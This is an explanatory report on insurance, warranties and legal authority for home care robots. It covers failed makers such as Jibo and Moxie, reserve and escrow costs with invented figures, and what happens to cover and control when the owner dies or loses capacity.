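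A maker's promise to fix its own defective robots is usually a guarantee of quality, and regulators rarely treat it as insurance. A promise looks more like insurance if a separate company sells it, the customer pays extra, and it covers events unrelated to the robot's quality, such as theft or fire. In *Re Digital Satellite Warranty Cover* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that independent companies selling repair plans for satellite television equipment were carrying on insurance business without authorisation.

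Most American states have a middle category, the service contract, for repairs needed because of defects or normal wear. It can often include accidental damage from handling as well. A model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which many states have adapted, gives the provider three ways to show that it can pay:

- insure its obligations;
- keep a reserve of at least 40 percent of what customers have paid, less claims, plus a deposit with the state; or
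- have a net worth of at least $100 million.

A provider that sells 1,000 contracts at $600 each and has paid no claims must hold a reserve of at least $240,000. This protects customers better than an ordinary warranty, for which American law generally requires no reserve.

A maker whose repair plan also pays $120 a day for a human aide is probably selling insurance, at least if it pays whatever the cause of the breakdown. It should buy that benefit from a licensed insurer. A promise to pay $120 for each day the maker misses its repair deadline is safer, because the maker is compensating Joan for its own delay.

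### Jibo, Moxie and Neato

Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, cost $899 when it reached customers in 2017. The company ran out of money the following year and sold its assets to an investment firm. In March 2019, the robots played a farewell message telling owners that the servers would soon be turned off. Jibo kept a few basic functions but lost most of what people had bought it for. The Japanese group NTT later acquired the technology to develop it for healthcare and education, which did little to help the original owners.

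A company that buys a failed maker's assets usually doesn't have to take over its warranties. Joan would have to claim her refund as an unsecured creditor, and unsecured creditors often recover a small fraction of what they are owed. She could also own a robot in perfect condition whose software belongs to a company she has no contract with.

Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 robot that helped young children practise social skills. In December 2024, the company announced that it would close after a funding round collapsed, and that Moxie would stop working without its cloud service. It offered no general refund, and parents had to explain the loss to their children.

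Embodied's engineers then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer, and sent the robots an update that allowed them to connect to it. The owner needed some technical skill and a paid OpenAI account for the robot's conversation. A robot that missed the update because it was in a cupboard could be left unable to connect. The plan also depended on employees who were willing to do the work and on servers that stayed up long enough to deliver the update. Customers could not have demanded either under a contract.

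When the German company Vorwerk closed the robot vacuum maker Neato in 2023, it promised to keep the vacuums' cloud service running for at least five years. It ended the service in 2025, citing security and regulatory demands, and owners then had to start their machines by hand. Vorwerk was still in business, so protection that applies only when a company goes bankrupt would not have helped them.

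### How much money to set aside

A maker can estimate its warranty costs by multiplying the number of robots by the failure rate, the repair cost and the number of years:

warranty reserve = units × annual failure rate × average repair cost × years

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 robots with a three-year warranty, 10 percent need a repair each year, and the average repair costs $1,500 including shipping. Ignoring interest and inflation, the reserve is 10,000 × 0.10 × $1,500 × 3 = $4.5 million, or $450 per robot.

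The estimate depends on the failure rate, which a new maker can't know. A design fault that required replacing the same $1,500 part in every robot would cost $15 million, more than three times the reserve.

Now suppose sales stop and the maker wants to keep the online service running for another five years. Computing and speech cost $180 per robot per year, or $9 million for 10,000 robots. Engineers and security cost $2 million a year however many robots remain, or another $10 million. A smaller maker with 1,000 robots has the same engineering bill:

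| Invented costs | 10,000 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs, three years | $4.5 million | $0.45 million |
| Computing and speech, five years | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Engineers and security, five years | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $23.5 million | $11.35 million |
| Per robot | $2,350 | $11,350 |

The small maker would have to set aside more than half of a $20,000 selling price. It probably couldn't, so families have good reason to worry about how many robots a company has sold. 1X says it took 10,000 orders for NEO in five days, so it may avoid the worst of this problem if it delivers them.

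The table also leaves out the cost of remote operators. Two hours of help a month at $25 an hour would cost $600 per robot per year, adding $30 million over five years for the larger maker. Makers can reasonably guarantee speech and alarms for years after sales end, but few could guarantee human operators for that long.

A "reserve" in a company's accounts may not be money in a separate bank account. Accounting rules require companies to record expected warranty costs as a liability, but companies can spend the cash on something else. Companies also don't normally record the cost of running a service after an unexpected closure. A healthy-looking balance sheet therefore gives Joan little assurance that anyone will pay for the servers.

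### Protecting owners if the maker stops

Code escrow is the cheapest of the usual protections. The maker deposits its source code with an independent company, which releases it if the maker stops providing the service. But the code is useless without the build instructions, the digital keys that make robots accept an update, and the right to use any AI model that the maker rents, and someone also has to run the service. The contract should tie the release to the end of the service rather than to bankruptcy, because courts may refuse to enforce a clause triggered by bankruptcy and a solvent company can also close a service.

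A ring-fenced fund provides the money to run the software. An independent trustee holds the cash, so the maker's creditors can't normally take it, and returns whatever is left when the support period ends. With the invented figures above, the larger maker would lock up $19 million, or $1,900 per robot. That is expensive for a young company, and the fund can still run short if computing prices rise. The fund works best together with escrow, which provides access to the software itself.

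Software for local use lets the robot work without the maker. If the maker designs it before launch, the owner can switch to it by changing a setting. Suppose designing it costs $3 million once, or $300 for each of 10,000 robots. Joan's robot might still walk, tidy and use simple speech, and perhaps its fall alarm could ring her phone directly. She would lose remote operators and eventually security updates. Publishing the code would let volunteers fix faults, but they could also change how a 30-kilogram machine moves around Peter. The maker could reduce this danger by opening the speech and alarm software while keeping the speed and force limits locked.

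Insurance can spread the cost over many makers. British home-improvement firms already sell insurance-backed guarantees, under which an insurer honours the firm's guarantee if the firm stops trading. Suppose a robot maker has a 20 percent chance of closing during the period. If it closes, the insurer pays the $19 million for five more years of service. The expected cost is $3.8 million, or $380 per robot. With the same margin and expense share as Joan's accident policy, the premium is about $680. An insurer would probably charge more, because every owner would claim at once.

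| Protection | Invented cost per robot, for 10,000 robots | What the owner keeps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code escrow | $5, at $10,000 a year for five years | A chance that someone restarts the service | Old code, missing keys or nobody to run it |
| Ring-fenced fund | $1,900, with any surplus returned | The full service, except remote operators | Costs exceed the fund, or nobody has the code |
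| Local software | $300 | Basic functions | No remote help, and security faults build up |
| Insurance | About $680 | The service or a refund | Lapsed premiums, or no cover for a voluntary shutdown |

When it sells the robot, the maker should pay the insurance premium for the whole period of cover, because a policy renewed each year would probably lapse just as the company ran out of money. The policy should also cover a solvent maker's decision to stop the service, but an insurer will resist this, since the maker could then close an unprofitable service at the insurer's expense. One compromise is for the insurer to pay the owners and then recover the money from the maker if it is still in business.

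For a small maker, local software looks like the best choice. Spread over only 1,000 robots, the same $3 million comes to $3,000 per robot. Paying two engineers a combined $500,000 a year to fix security faults for five years adds $2,500 per robot. The total of $5,500 is about half the $10,900 per robot needed to keep the whole online service running.

Joan can protect her money without the maker's help by subscribing instead of buying. After a year she would have paid $5,988 instead of $20,000, and she could stop paying if the robot stopped working. 1X's terms allow a minimum term, so she should check for one. But the maker may still own the robot, in which case a bankruptcy administrator could take it back. In Britain, paying by credit card can also help, because the card company is usually jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract on purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

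### Clauses worth asking for

The central clause should name the functions that the household relies on. "Online services" could mean anything, and a maker might end fall alerts while keeping the music player. A reasonable version could read:

> For five years from delivery, we will keep speech, fall alerts and safety updates working. We will give twelve months' notice before ending any of them. If we end one early, we will make it work without our servers or refund the unused part of the price.

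For a $20,000 robot with a 60-month term, the refund for a complete shutdown after 24 months would be $12,000. A refund for losing only speech is harder to calculate, so the contract should assign each function a share of the price. Otherwise, the maker could call speech a minor extra, even though it may be Peter's main reason for having the robot.

It seems reasonable to ask the maker for a five-year promise even though its cloud or AI supplier can change prices next month, because the maker can change suppliers and Joan can't. It also seems fair to let the maker replace one speech model with another if the robot keeps its voice and its memory of Peter. For fall alerts, the contract should require the maker to test any replacement and to warn the household at once if alerts stop working.

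The contract should set a deadline for repairs as well as a price. Joan could ask for a working robot within seven days, either her own or a loan, and $120 for each day after that. A two-week repair without a loan robot would then cost the maker $840. Her insurer's daily benefit should account for these payments so that she isn't paid twice for the same aide.

The maker should also copy the robot's memory before any repair and restore it afterwards. Unitree warns that maintenance may erase data and tells customers to make their own backup, which would be hard for many elderly owners. The backup holds recordings from inside a home, so the maker should encrypt it and delete its copy when the repair is finished.

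The warranty and any support Joan has paid for should transfer with the robot to a new owner. The maker may reasonably check that the new household is safe for the robot and remove the previous household's data, but neither justifies cancelling two years of prepaid service. The contract should let a relative or legal representative take over the account without resetting the robot, because a reset would erase what it has learned about Peter.

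## Keeping care and cover going when the owner dies or loses capacity

A warranty that passes to a new owner is useful only if somebody has the authority to take over the robot and enough money to keep its online service running. In the example household, Joan has both. If she dies, Peter will still depend on the robot, but the account, the payments and the home insurance will all be in her name.

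### Four events

Four events can leave the robot without the person who runs it or the person it looks after. The table is based on American law and the standard American home policy. In the last column, we assume that Joan has already lost capacity, the legal ability to make her own decisions, and that Claire has been managing her affairs.

| | Peter dies | Joan dies and Peter survives | Joan loses capacity | Claire becomes unavailable |
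|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may instruct the robot | Joan | Joan's executor, after a court appoints one | Claire, if her power of attorney allows it | A substitute named in the document, or a guardian |
| Who owns it | Joan | Joan's estate, then her heirs | Joan | Joan |
| Who pays | Joan | The estate, once someone can reach the money | Claire, from Joan's money | Nobody new until a substitute takes over |
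| Account and warranty | Continue | Depend on the maker's terms | Continue, if Claire can get into the account | Continue while automatic payments go through |
| Whom the home policy covers | Joan | Peter at home, the executor, and anyone properly looking after Joan's property | Joan and Peter at home | Joan and Peter at home |

Joan's death is the worst of these for Peter, because he may have nobody with authority over the robot for weeks. He would also lose his own decision-maker if he had given Joan a power of attorney before his dementia advanced. Under the Ohio law in Trellis' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, an agent's authority ends when the agent dies, loses capacity or resigns. Joan's death would then end both Claire's authority to act for Joan and Joan's authority to act for Peter. Claire might have to ask a court to make her Peter's guardian before she could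 decide whether the robot may film him.

### When the care recipient dies

If Peter dies first, Joan still owns the robot, gives it instructions and holds the insurance. But unless somebody changes the settings, the next morning the robot will still remind Peter to take his tablets. A maker could prevent this with one setting that turns off everything addressed to Peter without affecting Joan's functions.

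Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2012), in *Legal aspects of service robotics*, point out that a robot adapted to one person may be hard to withdraw at short notice when that person dies. They suggest that the provider and the user may want duties that outlast the service, such as handing the robot to someone else, deleting personal data and reversing changes to the home. They leave open who may use what the robot has learned if public health insurance paid for it.

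Joan shouldn't let anyone delete the robot's data too soon. If the robot had injured Peter, his claim would usually pass to his estate, and the logs could be the best evidence. If she has a robot policy, she should also tell the insurer that Peter has died, because a surcharge of about $590 a year for his frailty and dementia no longer has a purpose.

She may also want to give the robot away. Sony rehomes donated aibo robot dogs in hospitals and care facilities after wiping their data, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts ‘foster parent’ program for Aibo*. The new keeper pays a fee, and Sony uses robots beyond repair for parts, according to SlashGear's *Sony Creates An Aibo 'Foster Program' To Refurbish And Re-Home Aging Robot*.

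The programme suits a family with a robot that nobody wants. It wouldn't help Peter if Joan died first, because he would lose the robot. A humanoid is also harder to rehome than a robot dog. Someone would have to check that a 30-kilogram machine was safe for the new household, and 1X's pre-order terms don't allow customers to resell NEO.

### Authority after the owner's death

An agent acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. Joan's power of attorney makes Claire her agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, the principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of the death. Someone who deals with the agent can also rely on the agent's authority until they have notice themselves.

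Suppose Joan dies in hospital at nine, Claire renews the robot's online service at ten, and the hospital rings Claire with the news at eleven. The renewal is valid because Claire didn't yet know of the death, but at noon she can no longer use the power of attorney to order a repair. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that under the previous Restatement, an agent's authority generally ended at the moment of death even if nobody had told her, so the renewal would have been unauthorised too.

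State laws on powers of attorney also protect people who don't know about the death. Under Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* and California Legislature's *Probate Code section 4304*, what a person does in good faith without "actual knowledge" of the death binds the principal's successors. Notice in the Restatement is broader because it includes facts that a person has reason to know. The difference could matter to a maker whose servers hold a recording of paramedics in Joan's bedroom that no employee has heard.

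After Joan dies, Claire needs a new source of authority. If Joan's will names her as executor, an American court usually has to appoint her before she can deal with the estate. In England, an executor's authority comes from the will and begins at death, although a bank often wants to see the court's grant of probate before releasing money. German law allows a power of attorney that continues after death, which would spare Claire much of the delay.

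The robot becomes part of Joan's estate, and creditors or other heirs might want to sell it. Many American states let a surviving spouse keep household goods, possibly including a robot, up to a set value. It would be safer for Joan to leave the robot to Peter in her will, or to Claire on condition that Peter can keep using it. If Joan only subscribed, the maker may own the robot and could ask for it back.

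### Authority after a loss of capacity

An ordinary power of attorney can fail when a family needs it. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority unless a written document provides otherwise. A power of attorney that stays in force after that loss is called "durable". Most American states now treat a power of attorney as durable unless it states the opposite, but older documents may not qualify. Claire should therefore check hers while Joan can still sign a new one.

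In England and Wales, the equivalent is a lasting power of attorney, which comes in two kinds. One covers property and money, and Claire could use it while Joan still had capacity if Joan agreed. The other covers health and welfare and applies only to decisions that Joan can't make herself. Claire can't use either until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. She would probably need both for a care robot, because paying for the online service is a financial decision and letting the robot watch Joan in the bathroom is a welfare one. American families often need a separate health-care document for the same reason.

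If Joan has signed nothing, Claire has to ask a court to appoint a guardian or, in England, a deputy. This can take months, although courts can make urgent orders. A power of attorney from Joan would let Claire manage Joan's affairs but not those of her father, Peter, which need separate paperwork.

Capacity can also come and go. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, so an infection that leaves Joan confused for a week would not be enough. A maker should be at least as cautious before it locks her out of her robot. Someone who can't follow a bank statement may still be able to say that she doesn't want a robot in the bedroom.

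If Claire falls ill or dies, her authority ends unless the document names a substitute. If she is only on a long flight, she keeps her authority but has to leave any alarm to the neighbour, who has no authority. The robot's list of emergency contacts should therefore be separate from the list of people who may change its settings, and each list needs more than one name.

### Why the robot is not an agent

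Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement also defines agency as a relationship between persons. On this view, Joan's robot is not her agent, even though it acts for her and follows her instructions. If it orders groceries, the law will usually treat Joan as having ordered them with a tool. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann note that the law routinely attributes the use of technical tools to the user, although they consider whether learning robots might one day need some legal accountability themselves.

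Agency law is still a useful guide when the owner dies. The robot should suspend a standing order for $80 of groceries a week until an executor approves it, because the money now belongs to the estate. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority also ends when the agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree. By analogy, the robot should drop instructions that made sense only while Joan was alive, such as staying out of Peter's bedroom at night because she could hear him from the next room.

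The analogy between the robot and a human agent doesn't hold when someone has to give notice of a death. Claire can tell a human agent that Joan has died, but if she tells only the robot, the maker's staff may not find out. The maker needs staff who take reports of a death, and it should confirm each report in writing so that Claire can later prove when she made hers.

It also fails because a human agent who learns of the death has to stop acting for the principal, but a robot that shut down would leave Peter without an alarm. The robot should stop only the actions that need Joan's authority, such as spending her money, signing contracts and sharing her records. It can still call an ambulance for Peter, because that doesn't need her authority.

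### Getting into the account

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law that lets executors, agents and guardians ask companies for a person's electronic records. If the person named someone through a company's online tool, that choice overrides a will or power of attorney, which in turn overrides the company's terms of service. The company generally has 60 days to comply after it receives the required documents, and it doesn't have to disclose the contents of private messages unless the person consented.

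The Act covers access to records but doesn't oblige a maker to keep a service running. Sixty days is far too long for someone who relies on a fall alarm. Claire could use Joan's password, as many relatives probably would, but this may breach the maker's terms. It also may not work for long, because the maker might send login codes to Joan's phone, which will be cut off if nobody pays the bill.

Britain has no equivalent act, so families mostly depend on each company's procedure. German heirs are in a stronger position because the Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that the parents of a girl who had died inherited her contract with Facebook, including access to her account. By the same reasoning, Joan's heirs could probably take over her contract with the robot's maker.

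The makers' rules on transfers, such as 1X's consent requirement and Sony's compulsory reset, are reasonable when a robot is sold to a stranger but unsuitable when a widower already lives with it. A warranty limited to the "original purchaser" may also not cover Peter, since he would inherit the robot rather than buy it.

### The death clause in the American home policy

Under the standard form from Insurance Services Office, when the policyholder or a resident spouse dies, the policy covers the dead person's legal representative, but only for the premises and property it already covered. Insured members of the household stay covered only while they live in the home. Until a court appoints a representative, the policy also covers anyone with "proper temporary custody" of the dead person's property, but only in relation to that property.

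The clause could protect Claire in the first few weeks. If she takes charge of the robot and carelessly leaves it where a visitor trips over it, the policy could pay the visitor. The form doesn't define "proper" custody. A daughter who keeps the house running for her father probably has it, while a nephew who takes the robot home without asking probably doesn't. It is doubtful whether Claire has custody if she only steers the robot from another city.

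The clause doesn't help Peter if he is hurt, because the policy still excludes injuries to insured members of the household and he remains one. The exclusion applies only to people who meet the form's basic definition of "insured". Claire doesn't meet it, because she lives elsewhere and her cover comes from the death clause. If the robot injured both of them, the insurer might pay Claire's claim against Joan's estate, but it would not pay Peter's.

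PropertyCasualty360's *Part 9 Homeowners 6 Unit Owners Form Contract Analysis* (2024) discusses the same clause in the form for flat owners. In its example, a surviving spouse who stays in the home is covered until a court appoints a representative, who then takes over the cover. The clause itself seems more generous, since it sets no such end date for household members who still live there.

Moving house is a greater threat to Peter's cover. If he goes into a care home, he is no longer a resident of the household and loses his cover under Joan's policy. If he moves in with Claire, he becomes a relative in her household, and her policy will normally exclude his injuries too, though it might have paid him before the move.

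Insurers writing robot policies could model their treatment of estates on the American forms for separately listed property, which can cover an executor as long as the property itself is eligible. PropertyCasualty360's *Common Policy Provisions PM 00 01 12 02 Contract Analysis* (2026) explains that if the death condition leaves executors out, the insurer can add an Estates Endorsement. News reports about the robot policies on sale don't include enough of the terms to show whether any policy deals with the owner's death or incapacity, so a buyer would need to ask the insurer.

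### The death of a British policyholder

The general conditions of the home policy from Aviva, a large British insurer, have no equivalent death clause. They mention a policyholder's death only in a rule for joint policies, under which personal representatives can ask Aviva to remove the dead person's name. Anyone named on the schedule can change the policy or make a claim. If Joan and Peter are both named, Peter is still a policyholder after Joan dies, although his dementia may prevent him from managing the policy. If only Joan is named, Claire has to find out what the insurer will agree to.

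Insurers often agree to some form of continued cover after a policyholder dies. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4560418*, a woman told her mother's insurer about the death in November 2020. The insurer continued the cover in the daughter's name, as executor, until renewal and then for another year. She later complained that it had cancelled a policy and left her uninsured. In its *Lloyds home insurance guide*, Lloyds Bank offers to add someone with a financial interest in the home to the existing policy, after checking their details and whether the cover still suits them.

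Kingsley Napley's *Probate* (2019), a law firm's guide, warns that an executor who fails to insure the estate's property adequately could be personally liable for the loss. This gives the executor a strong reason to insure the robot quickly and list it separately, since the estate could lose a $20,000 machine in one uninsured theft.

### Missed payments, changes and empty homes

Under the standard American form, the insurer can cancel for non-payment with ten days' notice. It can post the notice to the address on the policy, and proof of posting counts as proof of notice. After Joan's death, a letter addressed to her would arrive at a house where the only resident has dementia. Aviva gives at least 14 days' notice of cancellation when a customer misses a payment under its monthly credit plan. Direct Line, another British insurer, gives at least seven days in *Your home insurance policy booklet*.

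The British policies also require customers to report changes. Aviva's customers must say if the adults covered by the policy change, and Direct Line's must report any change that could affect the cover. The American form has no such general duty, but it lets the insurer cancel with 30 days' notice if the risk has "changed substantially". PropertyCasualty360 gives the example of an unfenced pool with a tall diving board. An insurer might also count it as a substantial change if a man with dementia now spends every night alone with a humanoid robot.

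If Peter leaves, insurers may soon treat the house as empty. The American form stops covering vandalism and most glass breakage once a home has been vacant for more than 60 consecutive days. Direct Line also uses a 60-day limit, and lists a policyholder's death, a wait for probate and a move into residential care among the common reasons a home is left unoccupied. Its policy doesn't cover theft from the building while the home is unoccupied. Aviva has a similar exclusion, with a limit that varies by customer.

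Claire may be able to prevent this by staying at the house, depending on the policy's wording. Aviva counts a home as lived in if anyone with permission sleeps, cooks and bathes there at least two nights a week. Direct Line counts the time since "you" last consistently slept there, and "you" means the people named on the policy and the relatives who normally live with them. Claire's weekend visits would meet Aviva's test but probably not Direct Line's.

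### Ninety days after Joan's death

Suppose Joan and Peter live in the United States. Joan pays $100 a month for the robot's online service and pays for her home policy in instalments. Both payments come from a bank account in her name only. She has no separate policy for the robot. The dates below are invented, but none of the delays is unusual.

Joan dies after a stroke. Claire comes to stay, and on day 4 she tells the bank, which freezes the account. On day 10 the payment for the online service fails, and the maker emails a warning to Joan. Claire goes back to work on day 14. The aide still comes on weekday mornings and a neighbour looks in each evening, but Peter is alone with the robot at night.

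The maker suspends the online service on day 24, and the robot stops talking and can no longer call anyone. Claire rings the maker, which asks for proof that she represents the estate. The home policy ends on day 30; Peter had put the notice in a drawer. A court appoints Claire executor on day 40, and she sends the maker the proof it asked for.

Peter falls at two in the morning on day 47, and the aide finds him at eight. As in the earlier example, treatment costs $8,000 for his wrist and $22,000 for kidney damage.

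No insurance pays for any of this. The home policy never covered Peter's injuries, so its lapse made no difference to him. The lapse would have mattered if the aide had tripped over the silent robot on day 31 and sued, because the estate would have had to pay her itself. Peter could sue the maker, which would reply that nobody had paid for an alarm. His best answer is that the maker left a man with dementia without the service even after Claire had told it about the death. Courts have been more willing to look past an alarm company's contract terms when the company was reckless.

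On day 60 the maker transfers the account to Claire after a reset. By day 90, Peter is in a nursing home and the robot, which has no record of him, is standing in an empty house. The 60-day vacancy limit would expire on day 107, but the policy is no longer in force by then.

### A planned handover

Joan could avoid most of this if the maker and a robot insurer offered a planned handover. She would name Claire and a substitute as her successors when she set up the robot, and pay in advance for 90 days of service that nobody could use for anything else. The central clause could read:

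> If the owner dies or loses capacity, the robot will keep working in a limited mode for 90 days. We will not suspend alarms or cancel cover for missed payments during that period. We will warn every listed contact 30 days before the period ends.

The limited mode would keep the functions that Peter needs and suspend those that require Joan's authority.

| Function | During the 90 days |
|---|---|
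| Fall alarms and calls to listed contacts | Continue |
| Conversation, familiar routines and fetching things | Continue |
| Medication reminders | Continue for seven days, then stop unless a nurse or Peter's representative confirms them |
| Safety updates | Continue |
| Purchases and new contracts | Stop until an executor or other legal representative approves them |
| Remote driving | Only trained people whom Joan named in advance |
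| Live video | Off, except during an alarm |
| Logs and memory of Peter | The maker keeps a sealed copy, and nobody can reset the robot |

Peter could miss his tablets if the medication reminders stop too soon, or take a drug his doctor has withdrawn if they never stop. Continuing them for seven days gives the family time to ask a pharmacist. Peter isn't the robot's principal, but he should also be able to send it out of the room at any time without his wife's authority.

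| Day | Present terms | Planned handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claire's power of attorney ends | Claire reports the death and the limited mode starts |
| 4 | The bank freezes Joan's account | The bank freezes it, but Joan has prepaid for the robot |
| 24 | The maker suspends the alarm | The alarm still works |
| 30 | The home policy ends after a letter to Joan | Claire gets a copy of the warning and pays the instalment |
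| 47 | Peter falls and lies on the floor for six hours | The robot calls Claire and the neighbour, who arrives within half an hour |
| 60 | The maker resets the robot | Claire, now executor, receives a warning that 30 days remain |
| 90 | Peter is in a nursing home | Claire has taken over the contract or arranged other care |

Peter still breaks his wrist, because an alarm can't prevent a fall, but he probably avoids the $22,000 of kidney treatment. If the robot had knocked him over instead, the robot policy would have paid him, since the grace period kept it in force. The policy should cover him wherever he and the robot go during the 90 days, so moving to Claire's house doesn't leave him uninsured.

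The handover would cost little. Using the earlier figures, computing and speech cost the maker $180 a year per robot, or about $44 for 90 days. The insurer's expected losses are $560 a year, or about $138 for 90 days. If 6 percent of owners die each year, roughly the rate for American women of Joan's age, the combined cost averages about $11 a year for each robot sold. Many families would eventually pay the arrears, which would lower that figure, while grace periods for incapacity would raise it.

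American long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a care facility, already has similar protection. Under a model regulation that many states follow, customers can name someone else for the insurer to warn before the policy lapses. If a customer stopped paying because of cognitive impairment, the insurer must restore the policy if asked within five months of the lapse, once it has received the overdue premiums. A robot insurer could adopt both rules.

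### Fraud, surveillance and a robot left as sole carer

A false report of Joan's death could give a stranger or a greedy relative control of a machine with cameras inside her house. Requiring a death certificate before acting would prevent this, but Peter might lose his alarm while Claire waited for the document. It is better if the report at first only stops purchases and live video and gives the caller no new powers, because a fraudster then gains very little. The maker can alert every listed contact at once, let Joan cancel the change if she is alive, and ask for the certificate within 30 days.

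False claims of incapacity are harder to deal with, because Joan is still there and may disagree. A daughter who is honestly worried and one who wants control of the money may describe Joan in the same words. The maker should ask for a doctor's letter or a court order as well as the power of attorney, and tell Joan what Claire has requested. If Joan objects, the maker should leave her everyday instructions in place and suspend only large payments and risky movements until someone with legal authority decides.

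Surveillance can grow even without fraud. Joan may have agreed that Claire could look in by camera, but that was partly a decision about Joan's own privacy. After her death, the camera mostly shows Peter. The executor, who might be a bank or an estranged son, needs to know where the robot is and what it is worth but has no reason to see Peter getting dressed. Authority over the property should therefore not include access to the cameras. Whoever makes decisions for Peter should control that access and be able to see a record of each viewing.

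The greatest danger may come from a handover that works well, because Claire may put off finding someone to stay at night if the robot talks to Peter, reminds him about meals and answers her messages. A missed alarm does far more harm when Peter is alone. Joan's premium was based on one missed fall in fifty leading to serious harm while she slept in the next room. If that rises to one in five when he is alone, the expected cost of missed alarms rises from $44 to $440 a year, and the full premium from $1,000 to about $1,710.

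The limited mode should therefore require regular human contact. A listed person could confirm each day that someone has seen Peter, and if nobody did, the maker would call the substitute and then the care agency. After two days without an answer, the maker could ask the local authorities to check on him, if the family had agreed to this in advance. An insurer might want to cover Peter only if someone sleeps in the house, but a family that couldn't arrange this would lose its cover when it most needed it. Charging the higher premium for nights Peter spends alone seems fairer, and Claire could see from it how much risk she was taking.

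## Testing whether insurance and warranties make robots safer

Insurance can pay Peter quickly and still make the robot more dangerous, because a maker or owner who doesn't bear the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers have ways to reduce it, and some scholars think they can make their customers safer than uninsured ones. The evidence from fuel tanks, cars, workplaces and computer networks supports the narrower claim that insurers help when they can see which precautions customers take and charge more for leaving them out.

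### The maker's choice of care

In the standard model, a maker spends x on precautions for each robot, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the maker has to pay the whole loss L, it does best by minimising:

x + p(x)L

In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell says spending on precautions should stop when one more dollar would save exactly one dollar of expected harm. Suppose a hip fracture costs $60,000 and a maker can choose among four designs. The figures are invented and cover the robot's whole life.

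| Precautions | Cost per robot, x | Fractures per 1,000 robots | Expected harm, p(x)L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6 | $360 | $360 |
| Longer software tests | $60 | 3 | $180 | $240 |
| Tests and touch sensors | $150 | 1 | $60 | $210 |
| Tests, sensors and extra cameras | $260 | 0.5 | $30 | $290 |

An uninsured maker that pays for every fracture chooses the tests and sensors but leaves out the extra cameras, because they cost $110 and prevent only $30 of harm. The cameras would be worth buying if pain and lost independence brought the true cost of a fracture (L) above $220,000, but the maker would fit them only if courts awarded that much.

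Suppose the maker buys full cover from an insurer that can't tell the four designs apart. The premium is the same whatever the maker does, so the maker saves money by skipping every precaution. The insurer soon finds it is paying out $360 per robot and charges at least that. The maker then pays at least $360 per robot instead of $210, and six people per 1,000 robots break a hip instead of one.

If the insurer can see the design, it charges $60 for a robot with tests and sensors and $360 for one without them. The maker then chooses the sensors, as it would have without insurance. Inspection would be worth paying for if it cost less than $150 per robot, the difference between the two totals.

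A deductible requires no inspection, but in this example it has to be very large. A maker that pays the first $25,000 of each claim will run the longer tests but leave out the sensors. It fits the sensors only when its share passes $45,000, and the insurer then covers less than a quarter of the loss.

In Shavell's own example, partial cover does lead people to take more care. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. Someone with full cover doesn't take it and pays a $10,000 premium. Someone with $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution saves him an expected $1,200 and he takes it. His premium is $4,200. Shavell adds that partial cover doesn't always work, because people may be unwilling to bear enough of the risk to make them careful.

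Insurers can also raise the premium after a claim, a long-term arrangement covered in Winter's (2023) survey of insurance contracts. If each fracture adds $16,000 to the maker's premium in each of the next three years, the maker loses $48,000 per fracture and so fits the sensors. But a small maker's claims are a poor measure of how careful it is. A company with 1,000 robots and no sensors would have three fractures on average, but about 20 percent of the time it would have one or none.

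All this assumes the maker can pay. In Shavell's example, someone with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the $1,000 precaution is worth just $600 to him. A robot maker that expected to go bankrupt and pay only $15,000 of each $60,000 claim would take no precautions. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) describes the same problem with leaking fuel tanks, where small firms escape fines by declaring bankruptcy.

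Such a maker also has little reason to insure, since most of the premium would protect other people. Shavell shows that making insurance compulsory can lead the maker to take less care. If the insurer can't observe how careful the maker is, full cover removes even the weak incentive that the maker's own assets provided. A law that requires robot companies to insure should therefore also let their insurers inspect the robots and the release tests.

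### Insurers as private regulators

In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium and win customers. It has claims data that no court sees, and it loses money when it misjudges a risk. Insurers also pay for precautions that benefit other people. American car insurers have often given 20 percent discounts for a hidden tracking device that deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too.

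Their argument about products applies well to care robots. A health insurer that pays to treat Peter's hip is unlikely to ask which robot he lives with, let alone lower his premium for having a safer one. A product liability insurer deals with one manufacturer at a time and can examine its designs, quality controls and suppliers.

Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, answer that most of this only undoes some of the carelessness that insurance itself causes. In the table, an insurer that inspects the robot lowers the total cost from $360 to $210, the same as if the maker had no insurance.

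That objection is good when the maker can pay its debts but much weaker when it can't. An uninsured maker close to bankruptcy would take no precautions, so an insurer that inspected its robots would prevent fractures. Trout (2025) argues more generally in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can reduce harm only if something has already weakened the incentive to take care, such as bankruptcy, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. Insurers also need the means and a reason to act.

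Trout doubts that insurance does much to reduce ordinary product accidents, because customers already avoid products they believe to be dangerous. Insurers also put little effort into consumer policies, which are too small and varied to justify much individual attention. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Trout works for a company that helps insurers cover AI, so these doubts deserve some weight.

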